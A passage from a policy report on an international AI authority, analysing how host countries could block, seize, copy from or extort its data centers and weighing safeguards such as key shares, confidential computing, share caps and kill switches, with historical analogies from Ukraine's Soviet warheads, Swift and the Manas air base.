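If one host loses its site to a coup, the other hosts still have theirs. A practical attack on the cipher that protects the weights would be much worse, because whoever found it could decrypt every copy, including those stolen years earlier. The members could re-encrypt the authority's own copies with a better cipher, but they could not get the stolen ones back.

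Keys can also fail by locking out the authority itself. If four of the nine founders lost their shares in fires, wars or office moves, nobody could open the weights again, and the authority would have to train a new model. Extra copies of each share would prevent this but make the shares easier to steal. A destroyed data center costs billions of dollars to rebuild, but the model survives if the authority has a backup of the weights elsewhere.

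More importantly, the two vetoes cover different things. Keys protect a model wherever its encrypted copies are, but they don't stop the same chips from running another model. A host country can shut down anything running on its territory, permitted or not, though it can't stop copies in other countries. An authority could require both, so that a rogue member would need six key shares as well as working sites in several countries. Requiring both would also make the authority easier to paralyze, since a few founders with keys, one important host or a neighbor with drones could each halt it.

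The robustness argument is of little use to the smaller members in the case that most concerns Forethought, an American seizure of the project. Closing their own sites would not stop the American half of the compute, so they would still have to rely on the keys and the kill switches.

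## Holding the machines without being able to run them

A host state needs only custody, meaning physical possession of the site and its machines, to stop a data center, because a soldier can switch off the servers. To use the machines, the state also needs operating control, the ability to make them do what it wants. That takes a model whose weights it can read, the required keys and passwords, working software, trained staff, network links and, eventually, spare parts.

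A government that occupies a data center can stop the authority's work there. That power remains only a veto if the government can't easily run the machines it has seized. Otherwise, the seizure could give it a working AI system the same day.

### What a host would have to supply

The time a country would need to get a seized data center running depends mostly on what the authority leaves behind. Nobody has yet seized a large AI data center and tried to run it, so the times below are rough guesses, and they assume a country with a capable technology industry.

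| What the host needs | If the authority leaves it behind | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Same day | Days to install a published model; the authority's own model might stay locked for good |
| Keys and passwords | Same day | Days or weeks to wipe and reinstall ordinary servers; unknown if the chips themselves refuse to start |
| Software | Same day | Days to run a model; months to train a large one |
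| Staff | Same day, if they cooperate | Weeks or months to recruit |
| Network links | Hours | Days or weeks to connect domestic users |
| Spare parts | Months or years before the store runs out | Capacity shrinks from the first month |

A host that cannot read the authority's model weights can still use the authority's chips. Companies such as Alibaba publish the weights of capable models, and the software to run them is free. Encrypting the authority's weights protects its own model but doesn't prevent the host from running another. To prevent that, the authority would also have to lock the chips, for example by making them stop working unless they receive a newly signed permit.

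Running a model is also much easier than training one. Each copy of a finished model uses a few chips, so a broken server stops only the copies on it. In a large training run, one fault can interrupt the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Network links alone could fail that often. Even if each link between a server and the network lasted five years on average, one of 100,000 would fail within half an hour, according to *MCCL* (2026).

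Experienced teams have learned to manage frequent failures. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model, it spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). A later job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training, although hardware faults caused 78% of its interruptions (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026)). Its software handled many of the restarts automatically. A host that seized the chips without that software, or without the people who understood it, might at first lose closer to the share of time that Meta lost with OPT-175B.

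A lack of spare parts would take longer to matter. *ReviveMoE* also cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If a host could repair nothing, those rates would leave it with 54–78% of its machines after a year and 29–62% after two. It would probably do better, since technicians can build one working server from two broken ones. But faults in the GPUs' memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, and that memory is built into the same package as the processor, so a technician would have to replace the whole GPU. The manufacturer would presumably refuse to sell replacements to a government that had just seized a data center.

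### Flying airliners without their makers

Something similar has happened with aircraft in Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions forced Western leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. The airlines kept hundreds of the planes and went on flying them, losing only the parts, updates and repairs that Boeing and Airbus had provided. They had operating control from the first day because they already had the pilots, mechanics and airports.

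Four years later, most of the fleet was still flying, but many planes were grounded. The 11 airlines that carry over 90% of Russia's passengers had 130 of their 673 aircraft out of service in June 2026, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) called the number of groundings at several airlines unusually high. *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane* (Tescan, 2026) reported that in October Moscow asked Vietnam to lease it passenger planes with crews and maintenance, after Ethiopia had refused.

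The headline of Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) probably overstates the problem. About four fifths of the 673 aircraft were still available, and airlines always have some planes in maintenance. The 673 also appear to be the airlines' whole fleets, not only the unreturned planes. The Russian government seems to expect to use the foreign planes for years, since its transport ministry has proposed letting airlines fly them until the end of 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026).

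A ban on parts would probably be just as slow against a data center. It might even be slower at first, because a cluster can keep running models with a tenth of its chips dead, whereas a plane cannot take off without a working engine. If the authority only withheld parts, a host that already had readable weights and willing staff could use the site for years.

### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine had the opposite problem, because it held weapons it could not launch. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads on Ukrainian territory, along with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers, according to Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022). Counts of the cruise missiles vary from 588 to more than 1,000. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), an exchange among historians and a former American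 negotiator, gives a total of about 1,900 strategic warheads. Thousands of smaller weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992.

Moscow kept operational control. The leaders of the four former Soviet republics with strategic weapons had agreed to decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line, but only the Russian president had the briefcase and code to authorize one. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button". In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could build one into the system without Russian agreement.

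Kravchuk settled for a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. The veto depended on the general staying loyal to Kyiv, and no crisis ever tested it. Holding the silos did not help Ukraine much, because a crew can launch a missile within minutes. A government that wants to stop a three-month training run has far more time to get its own people into the data center.

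Even the question of who had custody took decades to settle. Budjeryn wrote in a book that Moscow still controlled the central warhead stores. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the 1993–1994 talks, objected that Ukrainian officials had told him their own personnel ran the stores, and that retired Russian officers had later confirmed it. Budjeryn accepted the correction after reading a former missile commander's account, which dated the transfer to 1992. The Russian officers told Pifer they had trusted the Ukrainians to act responsibly, largely because they had served together.

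Other units had less certain loyalties. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that in February 1992, crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Belarus, supposedly for training, and then on to Russia for good. Engineers loyal to an AI authority could more easily deprive a host of a data center's contents, by erasing them before leaving.

#### How soon Ukraine could have closed the gap

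Sinovets and Budjeryn cite 1993 estimates that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain launch control. Ukraine had an unusual advantage because Ukrainian companies had made much of the equipment. One had built guidance systems for a different Soviet missile, and another had produced the devices that blocked unauthorized launches.

But the missiles were poorly suited to deterring Russia. The 46 newer ones, built in Ukraine, had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometers, so they could not hit European Russia. The 130 older ones could probably have reached Moscow, but they used highly toxic fuel and were due to wear out in 1998. The bombers' cruise missiles had the weakest protection. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, called their coded locks "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

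Ukraine would have needed longer to become able to maintain the nuclear arsenal than to learn to fire it, because it had no plants to enrich uranium or make warheads. In 1993 its space agency concluded that the country could build such plants, along with a new control system for the newer missiles, for about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected the existing warheads to expire within 5 to 10 years, after which reprocessing their material would cost $400–500 million a year.

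Historians and former officials disagree mainly about emphasis. Sinovets and Budjeryn stress that Ukraine started with more than India, Pakistan or North Korea had when they began their bomb programs. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* says Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". Pifer emphasizes that it would have needed either Russian help, which was very unlikely, or large investments during a severe economic slump. Both views can be right, since months of work might have let Ukraine fire a weapon once but not maintain a force for decades.

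Ukraine never tried to take independent control of the weapons, so the estimate of 6 to 18 months is a guess by outsiders. Ukraine's chief of general staff said nobody had ordered the staff to plan for independent control. In 2017, Sinovets and Budjeryn found little sign that Ukrainian leaders thought of the weapons as a deterrent, although Sinovets wrote in the 2025 exchange that Kravchuk had apparently been interested in exploring one. Reports from 1993 that Ukrainians had tampered with the control system are hard to separate from Russian efforts to raise the alarm.

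An AI authority's members would differ greatly in their ability to copy Ukraine's advantage. American companies design most AI chips, so the US would be the host most likely to have the makers of the locks on its own territory. If New Zealand seized a site, it would have to start almost from nothing.

#### What custody was worth without the codes

Ukraine got a lot in exchange for nuclear weapons it could not fire. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and the US paid to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. That December, the US, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine also gave Russia some missiles and bombers in return for debt relief. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

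Ukraine got money and fuel in return for the Soviet nuclear weapons it held, but not lasting security. It had wanted legally binding security guarantees, which Washington refused to give, and Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders in 2014 and again in 2022.

Part of the payment did not depend on whether Ukraine could ever launch the missiles, because the uranium had commercial value. The chips in a locked data center would too, if the host could resell or reuse them. Other governments also worried that Ukraine might eventually gain control of the weapons. Kazakhstan had 1,040 missile warheads but no missile industry, and Budjeryn thought it would have found seizing and retargeting the missiles nearly impossible. It got much less than Ukraine when it tried to bargain. Its president called the country a temporary nuclear state in the spring of 1992, then agreed that May to give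 up the weapons.

The contrast suggests that custody is worth more to a host that might become able to use what it holds. It is only weak evidence, because Kazakhstan had also just signed a security treaty with Russia and was seeking American oil investment, so it had less reason to hold out.

In 1994, a Russian deputy defense minister offered Ukraine an arrangement similar to one that members of an AI authority might want. According to Ukraine's chief of general staff, the missiles would have stayed in Ukraine under Russian operational control, but Ukraine would have administered the units and been able to block a launch. Some generals on both sides liked the idea. Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped it because running the weapons jointly would have required a close alliance with Russia, the country Ukraine most feared. A government may likewise refuse to host machines that only a party it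 distrusts can run, even if hosting them gives it a veto.

### Keeping the weights locked inside the chips

Encrypting files on a disk is not enough to protect a model in use, because ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate anything. Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data and weights protected even while the chips use them, so that whoever runs the building cannot read them. An authority could use it as follows:

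1. It stores only encrypted weights at the site and keeps the key elsewhere.
2. When a server starts, its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing that fingerprint. This is called remote attestation.
3. The keyholders, who may be in other countries, check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software they have approved.
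4. If it does, they send the key through an encrypted channel to the protected hardware, which decrypts the weights for use there.

If a host installs its own software, the fingerprint changes and the keyholders refuse to send the key. If it cuts the power before going in, the servers lose the contents of their working memory and need the key again, so a government that exercised its veto this way would also lock itself out.

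A host that took over the servers while they were running might not be able to read the weights, but it could use the model if the software accepted requests from anyone. To prevent this, the authority would need software that accepted only signed requests and shut down when its permit expired.

Confidential computing is now fast enough for everyday use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, with the protection on and off. With the right settings, the protection made running models about 1–3% slower. Standard software sometimes lost 30–40% of its performance, which the paper traced to settings and program designs that operators can change. Training on all eight GPUs was 10–13% slower because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged.

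Those results cover a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, so the overhead for a training run on 100,000 GPUs is unknown. They work for Confidential.ai and so have a reason to present the technology favorably, though Nvidia has reported similarly low overhead for running models. They assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead.

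People with physical access to the machines have defeated current versions of this protection. This is a serious problem for an international authority, because a host state can get that access whenever it wants.

Two proposed remedies are meant to show a distant user where a machine is. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes that each organization issue a certificate for every protected processor it manages, based on the processor's unique identifier. A user would check this certificate along with the attestation report, and refuse to send secrets to a machine that might be in a private workshop. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the attestation report with evidence from a second security component that the data center's owner vouches for.

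Neither remedy is meant to protect a machine from the people guarding it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a trusted third party, reasoning that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. But a government that has just sent police into the building has probably already accepted damage to its reputation.

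Sakurai's design would still let the authority immediately cancel the certificates of seized machines, so that no keyholder would send them another key by mistake. This would not recover keys or weights already inside the machines.

For now, an authority would have to assume that confidential computing would only delay a country that seized its machines from running the models on them, and that the delay could be of any length. The authority could keep its most dangerous models out of countries it did not trust, but those countries would then lose any physical veto over those models.

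### The company that runs the building

A data center's operator is often based in neither the host country nor the country that made the chips. The operator manages the passwords, monitors the machines and employs the people who repair them. It can usually shut the servers down remotely or lock out their users. A host country may therefore have custody of a site while a foreign company runs it and can also shut it down.

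American companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the 775 data center projects outside the US that Richardson, Yi and colleagues reviewed in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and called the result an initial estimate. They think the US government could use these operators to regulate chips already abroad, which export controls on new chips cannot do.

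This could upset the even split between the US and the other founders in Forethought's plan. Suppose American companies ran 48% of the foreign half too. The US could then shut down about 74% of the total compute, 50% through its control of American territory and 24% through orders to its companies. It could block any task that needed more than 26% of the compute, even though half the machines were in other countries.

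The company's off-switch is weaker than the host's if the two governments fall out. The host's police can keep a site closed whatever the operator wants, but an operator that locks the servers remotely may only delay a host that has good engineers and ordinary chips. Since either side can stop the site, it runs only while neither government objects. A small host's partner in Washington might stop the local machines before the host had considered doing so.

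The authority could avoid this dependence by hiring a local operator or training its own staff in each country. But a local operator would give the host the people it needed to run a seized site. A foreign operator makes it harder for the host to run the machines it holds, but it also gives another government a say.

### How the gap changes with time

A lock does not guarantee a minimum delay like the year the 1946 consultants counted on. A host's chances of getting past the lock improve the longer it holds the machines. Its technicians could take their time examining them, somebody elsewhere might publish a new flaw, and the host could recruit former employees of the authority or the chipmaker.

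The host could prepare long before a seizure, since the machines would be on its soil from the day the site opened. It could place loyal engineers on the staff, stock up on parts and test its own software on similar chips. The spare parts and local technicians that the authority would rely on if a host turned foreign engineers away would also let the host keep the site running after a takeover.

Seized chips lose value while the host works on the locks. If world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a seized cluster's share of it would fall to 38% of its original level after a year, even if every chip still worked. With IBM's failure rates and no repairs, the share would fall to between 21% and 30% of that level. A lock that held for a year would therefore remove most of the advantage a host could gain from the hardware.

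It would do less to reduce the danger from the weights. A year-old model would probably be well behind the authority's newest one, but if it could help design a biological weapon when it was seized, it could still do so when the host unlocked it.

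## When a host takes over a site instead of stopping it

A host state that can get past the locks on a site can switch the machines off, but it can also use the site for its own ends, which this report calls host-state capture. Capture takes three forms. The host can run the site for itself. It can take what the site holds, such as model weights, unpublished research or other members' data. Or it can demand concessions by threatening to close the site.

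To run the site itself, a host needs operating control and enough chips to make the takeover worthwhile. To copy a model, it needs weights it can read but almost no chips. Extortion requires only physical custody of the site, because the host only has to threaten to cut the power.

In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked a group of experts how countries could share sensitive nuclear work such as uranium enrichment. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), uses the term "breaking out" for the danger that a host takes over a joint plant. The host would expel the foreign staff, end its inspections by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and operate the plant alone.

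### The range between a veto and a takeover

The takeover share, r, is the fraction of the authority's compute that a host would need to do something useful or dangerous alone. A host with a share s can take over if s is at least r and it has operating control. It can block one of the authority's tasks if s is larger than the spare capacity, 1 − q. By size alone, then, a host has a veto without a takeover option if

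1 − q < s < r

A share can satisfy this only if r is larger than 1 − q, meaning anything the host might want to do alone must require more compute than the authority can spare.

With five equal hosts, each has 20% of the compute. Each can block a task if q is above 0.8, and none can take over alone if r is above 0.2. The limits for other numbers of equal hosts are:

| Equal hosts | Share of each | Each has a veto if q is above | None can take over alone if r is above |
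|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Adding hosts makes it harder for one to take over alone, but the authority has to run with less spare capacity for each host to keep its veto. Hosts can also leave together. If r were 0.3, none of the five could take over alone, but any two would have 40% between them.

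A host with half the compute, like the US in Forethought's plan, could probably both block the authority's task and run one of its own. For example, it could stop a record training run that needed 90% of the machines, then use its own half for something smaller. It would have only one of these powers if it wanted to do exactly what the authority was doing, on the same schedule. It could then block a task that needed more than half the machines, or do the task alone if it needed half or less.

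A host's private chips can help it take over the authority's work but not block it. If a host owns chips equal to a fraction p of the authority's total, it has enough compute for a takeover once s + p reaches r. If the authority had the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, the US would have enough compute to do anything the authority could, even without hosting any of its sites, because the US already had slightly more than that on the October 2025 count. It would first have to take those chips from the companies using them.

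Keeping each host's share below r gives the members some protection if the locks fail and a host gains operating control.

### The same sites, two different tasks

Suppose a training run would take 81 days on all the authority's compute, and the authority wants it done in 90. Then q is 0.9, and any of five equal hosts can block it by closing its site, because the other four would need 101 days.

A host that tried the same run on its own fifth of the chips would need 405 days, and longer as broken chips accumulated. Whether it has a takeover option depends on how long it is willing to wait. If it wants the model within a year, r is 81/365, or 0.22, so its 20% share falls just short. If it can wait two years, r is 0.11 and its share is more than enough, though by then its model would probably be far behind everyone else's.

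Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The trillion-weight model considered earlier needs perhaps 20 H100s per copy, including working space, so r is 0.00002 for an authority with a million H100s. Even a thousand copies, each handling many requests at once, would need only 2% of the authority's compute. For one copy, there is a range between veto and takeover only if the authority has less than 0.002% of its compute to spare, so in practice the range doesn't exist.

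The five-host layout could therefore prevent a host from training a new model but not from using the model already on its servers. Only the locks protect against that use. Better algorithms also lower r for training, so a share that looked harmless when members signed the treaty may become dangerous later.

Uranium enrichment has the same mismatch. The IAEA noted that enough centrifuges for one bomb would fit in a large office conference room. Urenco, a company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, could do about 6 million units of enrichment work a year at its three plants in 2005. A bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, less than a thousandth of that. The host may not have to start with natural uranium, because ordinary power plant fuel has already had six tenths of the enrichment work that weapon-grade uranium needs. If the host seizes a finished AI model, the authority has already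 done all the expensive work.

### Swift's copy in America

A host can extract data lawfully and quietly while the site keeps working. Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. In 2001 it had one operating center in Europe and one in the US. According to Swift, it processed messages at both simultaneously so that it wouldn't lose any. The message for a payment between two European banks therefore left a copy in the US.

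After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on Swift's American operations. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) describes these as mass requests that were not limited to named individuals and included European transactions. Swift's centers kept messages for 124 days. The Treasury held the data it received in a "black box" and searched it for links to terrorism.

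Swift did negotiate limits. Each search had to start from a known connection to terrorism, and Swift's own auditors reviewed every query, according to Swift. Swift told its board and its central bank overseers about the program, but not the roughly 7,800 financial institutions that used its network. American newspapers revealed it in June 2006, nearly five years after the attacks. That September the Belgian commission found that Swift had made "substantial errors of judgement", though in December 2008 it concluded that the company had complied with Belgian law.

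By then Swift had decided to change where it stored messages. The redesign had a budget of €150 million and included a new center in Switzerland, according to Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones*. Privacy was one reason for the change, but Swift also wanted more capacity, better resilience and lower costs. Since early 2010 messages between European customers have stayed in Europe. Swift already had a copy of the data at its other European center, and the Swiss center replaced the American one as the backup.

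Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge who had reported on the American program for the European Commission, warned that moving the data might seriously compromise the program (Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009)). But an EU-US agreement that took effect in August 2010 made Swift subject to binding requests for data held at its European center (Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*). The move gave European governments a say over American access without ending it. Messages between a European and an American bank are still stored in all three centers (Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*).

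The US hosted one of two centers but could reach all the data. An AI authority that put a full copy of its model in every country would be exposed in the same way, because a host could order the local operator to hand over weights or records and keep quiet about it. Capping each host's share of the chips would not prevent this. Brookings warns that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests.

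Encryption would give an AI authority some protection that Swift lacked. Swift encrypts messages in transit but decrypts them in its central systems for some checks, so it could produce readable copies. An authority whose weights never left protected hardware might have nothing readable to hand over, unless the host ordered the operator to change the software.

### Spies in the server room

A host that wanted to leave no paperwork could spy on the site instead. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe how this might work in data centers where several companies rent space. Short-term contractors constantly swap servers there, and one of them could plant a listening device near a rack or replace a part with an altered one that sends information elsewhere. Shah and Feldman argue that this takes far less effort than a complicated hack and is easier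 overseas, away from American oversight.

Their article is mainly about Chinese and American companies renting space in the same building. It is evidence that sharing a building creates an opportunity to steal model weights, but it gives no example of anyone doing so. A host government would have more opportunity than a neighboring tenant, since it can license the contractors, run the background checks and inspect parts at customs. An authority that had the building to itself would have no neighboring tenants, but it would still need local contractors such as electricians.

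A host might also steal the chips. Brookings notes that GPUs such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger designs are much harder to steal. Missing chips would show up in an inventory, but a host that quietly copied the model could keep its seat and vote in the authority.

### Raising the price after the site is built

Before an authority chooses a site, countries have to compete to host it, perhaps with cheap land and low taxes. Once it has built there, it can't easily leave, and the host can ask for better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises whenever one party makes an investment that would be worth much less anywhere else and the other party can then change the deal.

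Raymond Vernon, an American economist, described the international version in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A government offers a foreign company generous terms because it needs the company's money and skills and nobody knows whether the project will succeed. Once the company has built a profitable mine, the risk is over and the mine can't be moved. The original terms then look too generous, and the government raises taxes or takes part ownership. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

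Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) similarly argue in *The Compute Coalition* that a government can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centers on its territory than with one serving it from abroad. They think a country hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that compute offline.

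Their financial model gives an idea of how much a host could demand. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. In most of the countries they studied, a new project takes two to three years to go from approval to running chips. At that monthly rate, two years without such a site would cost an authority almost $5 billion if it could rent no other capacity. The true figure would be lower, since older chips earn less and some capacity is usually for rent. Still, the authority might sensibly pay a few hundred million dollars to keep the site open.

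Computer equipment makes up most of a data center's cost. The authority could in theory ship it to another country, but the host controls the roads and the customs office, so it can keep the chips as well as the building.

Kyrgyzstan used this kind of leverage over an American air base. The US had been flying troops and supplies to Afghanistan through Manas airport, near the Kyrgyz capital, since 2001. In February 2009 President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced that he would close the base, just after Russia promised his government more than $2 billion in loans and aid. The US was about to send more troops to Afghanistan and had no equally convenient base to use instead. In June Kyrgyzstan agreed to let the Americans stay, and the rent rose from $17.4 million to $60 million a year.

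Kyrgyzstan's leverage probably came more from the timing than from the money the US had spent on buildings. The new rent was also easy to pay because it was tiny compared with the cost of the war. A host of AI data centers might likewise get more by asking for something modest in the middle of an important training run than by demanding a large sum. It might ask for early access to a model or support in a vote instead of money.

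Vernon's argument fits mines better than data centers. A mine can produce for decades with the same shafts, whereas a data center needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so a host that extorted the authority might not get the next shipment. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that foreign manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power over time the way mining and oil companies had. The authority could install chips in small batches so that the host always had more to gain from the next one, though a host that expected an intelligence explosion soon might not care about future batches.

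A host that can stop a training run because it thinks the run is unsafe can also threaten to stop it unless the authority lowers its fees. The members can't remove this danger and keep the physical veto, because both depend on the host's power to stop the run. If the authority buys enough spare capacity to ignore the threat, the host loses its veto too.

### Remedies and what they cost

None of the usual remedies works against all three forms of capture:

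| Remedy | Host runs the site | Host copies the model | Host extorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each host's share | Helps if the cap is below r | No effect | Lowers the price it can ask |
| Small or neutral hosts | Fewer engineers and private chips | Depends on local laws and spies | Little effect |
| Mixed-nationality staff | Raises the alarm and removes skills | More witnesses, but more possible spies | Little effect |
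| No full copy at any site | Host can still run other models | Strong unless it gets the other parts | Makes it worse |
| Disabling devices held by others | Strong if they survive tampering | No effect if nobody notices | Little effect |

#### Capping shares

A 20% cap would require at least five hosts and cut the American share in Forethought's plan by more than half. The other founders would struggle to make up the difference. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia and South Korea, two of the nine proposed founders, had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation as of June 2026.

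Building there would take time, since new data centers can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $540 million in value. If losses grew in proportion to size, moving a gigawatt of capacity to a country where building took a year longer would cost more than $5 billion. That might be a reasonable price for an authority worth hundreds of billions, but the US would be paying part of it to reduce its own power.

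#### Choosing small or neutral hosts

The IAEA linked the risk of breakout to putting a plant in a country that didn't already have the technology. Eurodif, a joint enrichment company, avoided that risk by putting its only plant in France, which already had nuclear weapons and so would have gained little by seizing it. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran helped finance the plant but had no access to the secret technology.

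This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because a country with a million chips can put another million to work, while a country with nuclear weapons has little use for another enrichment plant. An AI authority would do better with hosts that have few chips and few engineers of their own. But a stronger state might take the site from them, as with the earlier proposals to base a world police force in small countries.

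Small countries also have small grids. A one-gigawatt data center would use about a fifth as much electricity as the whole of New Zealand does now. A small, poor country can also extort a superpower, as Kyrgyzstan did. Swift looked for suitable infrastructure, skilled staff and good data protection law when it chose Switzerland. An AI authority would want the same things, but skilled staff would also help the host run a site it had seized.

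#### Mixing nationalities

A multinational staff makes secret misuse harder, because people from several countries would have to keep the secret. Expelling the foreign staff would also alert the other members. The IAEA hoped such an alert would come "within the 3 months necessary to do something about it". Members would have much less time to respond if the seized site held a working model.

Urenco went further and divided the work among three countries. By 2005 it designed plants in Britain, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. A country that left could have kept its existing plant running but would have had great difficulty making centrifuges for a new one. Most hosts that seized AI chips would likewise be unable to make more.

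The drawback of employing foreign staff is that any of them may be working for a foreign government. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's bomb program. An AI authority with staff from nine countries in every building would be harder for one host to capture, but any of the nine would have a better chance of stealing the model.

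#### Keeping the model in pieces

If no site has all the weights, a host that seizes its site can't run the authority's model. But the authority would have to give up data parallelism, which puts a full copy of the model at each site, and accept a slower and more fragile model. Each host would also hold a part that the others needed, so even the smallest host would have a chance to extort the rest.

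Backups reduce that leverage but put more of the model within one government's reach. Swift faced the same problem on a smaller scale. It divided its messages by region but still keeps each one in at least two centers because it can't risk losing them.

Keeping only the most dangerous models out of less trusted countries would be cheaper, but those countries would then have no veto over them. Brookings likewise argues that the US should decide which kinds of AI work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than whether to build abroad.

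#### Letting other members disable the site

In 2006 Geoff Forden and John Thomson proposed that a multinational company enrich uranium in Iran, at a plant that was never built. Governments would own the company and lease Iran's existing equipment, the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk reported (2006). The plan included a self-destruct mechanism for the centrifuges. One option was to design a bearing, a part that is very hard to make, to break if the rotor stopped (Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006)). Iran could then have kept the machines spinning, but stopping them to take them apart would have ruined them.

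The kill switches in Forethought's plan would leave the decision to people instead. If any one of the nine leaders could use them, every member, including those that hosted nothing, would have a veto over every site. A hacker or a single angry government could then shut down the whole authority. If six had to agree, a host that had seized a site could keep it running by persuading only three of the other eight to refuse.

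A mechanism like the one proposed for Iran would avoid that vote, but it would conflict with the physical veto. If chips destroyed themselves whenever they lost power, a host could no longer cut the electricity for a week in protest without destroying the chips. Confidential computing already offers a milder version, since a power cut wipes the keys from the servers' memory. The chips survive, so the host could still try to break their locks.

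## Whether a host would use its power: law, cost and retaliation

A government that can switch off an AI authority's data center may have good reasons not to, including that doing so would usually be illegal. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes UN premises inviolable, so the host country's officials may not enter without permission. It also protects UN property from search, confiscation and "any other form of interference". The convention covers only the UN, but other international organizations have similar agreements with their hosts, and an AI authority would probably ask for one too.

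The Swiss Federal Council's *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat und der Europäischen Organisation für Kernphysikalische Forschung* (1955), which sets out CERN's legal status in Switzerland, bars Swiss officials from the site unless CERN's director-general agrees, and forbids any authority to seize CERN's property. Austria promised more in the headquarters agreement reprinted in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). Austria must use its powers to keep the agency supplied with electricity, water and gas, and in a shortage it must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential departments. A host that made the same promises to an AI authority could not lawfully cut its power or send in police without its consent.

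Both agreements leave the host some power to protect itself. Switzerland kept the right to take precautions for its own security, but it must contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow. The IAEA must agree on safeguards with Austria before running any research facility that might endanger health or safety. A host might argue that clauses like these cover a dangerous training run. But a tribunal might not accept that a right to protect the country includes a right to overrule the organization, and it would probably decide long after the run had ended. Switzerland can also leave its agreement with CERN if talks on changing it fail, but only with two years' notice.

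The host would have a better legal case if another member had already broken the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state especially affected by a serious breach suspend the treaty between itself and the state responsible. The convention normally requires three months' notice, about the length of a large training run, but makes an exception for special urgency.

### An immunity that did not hold

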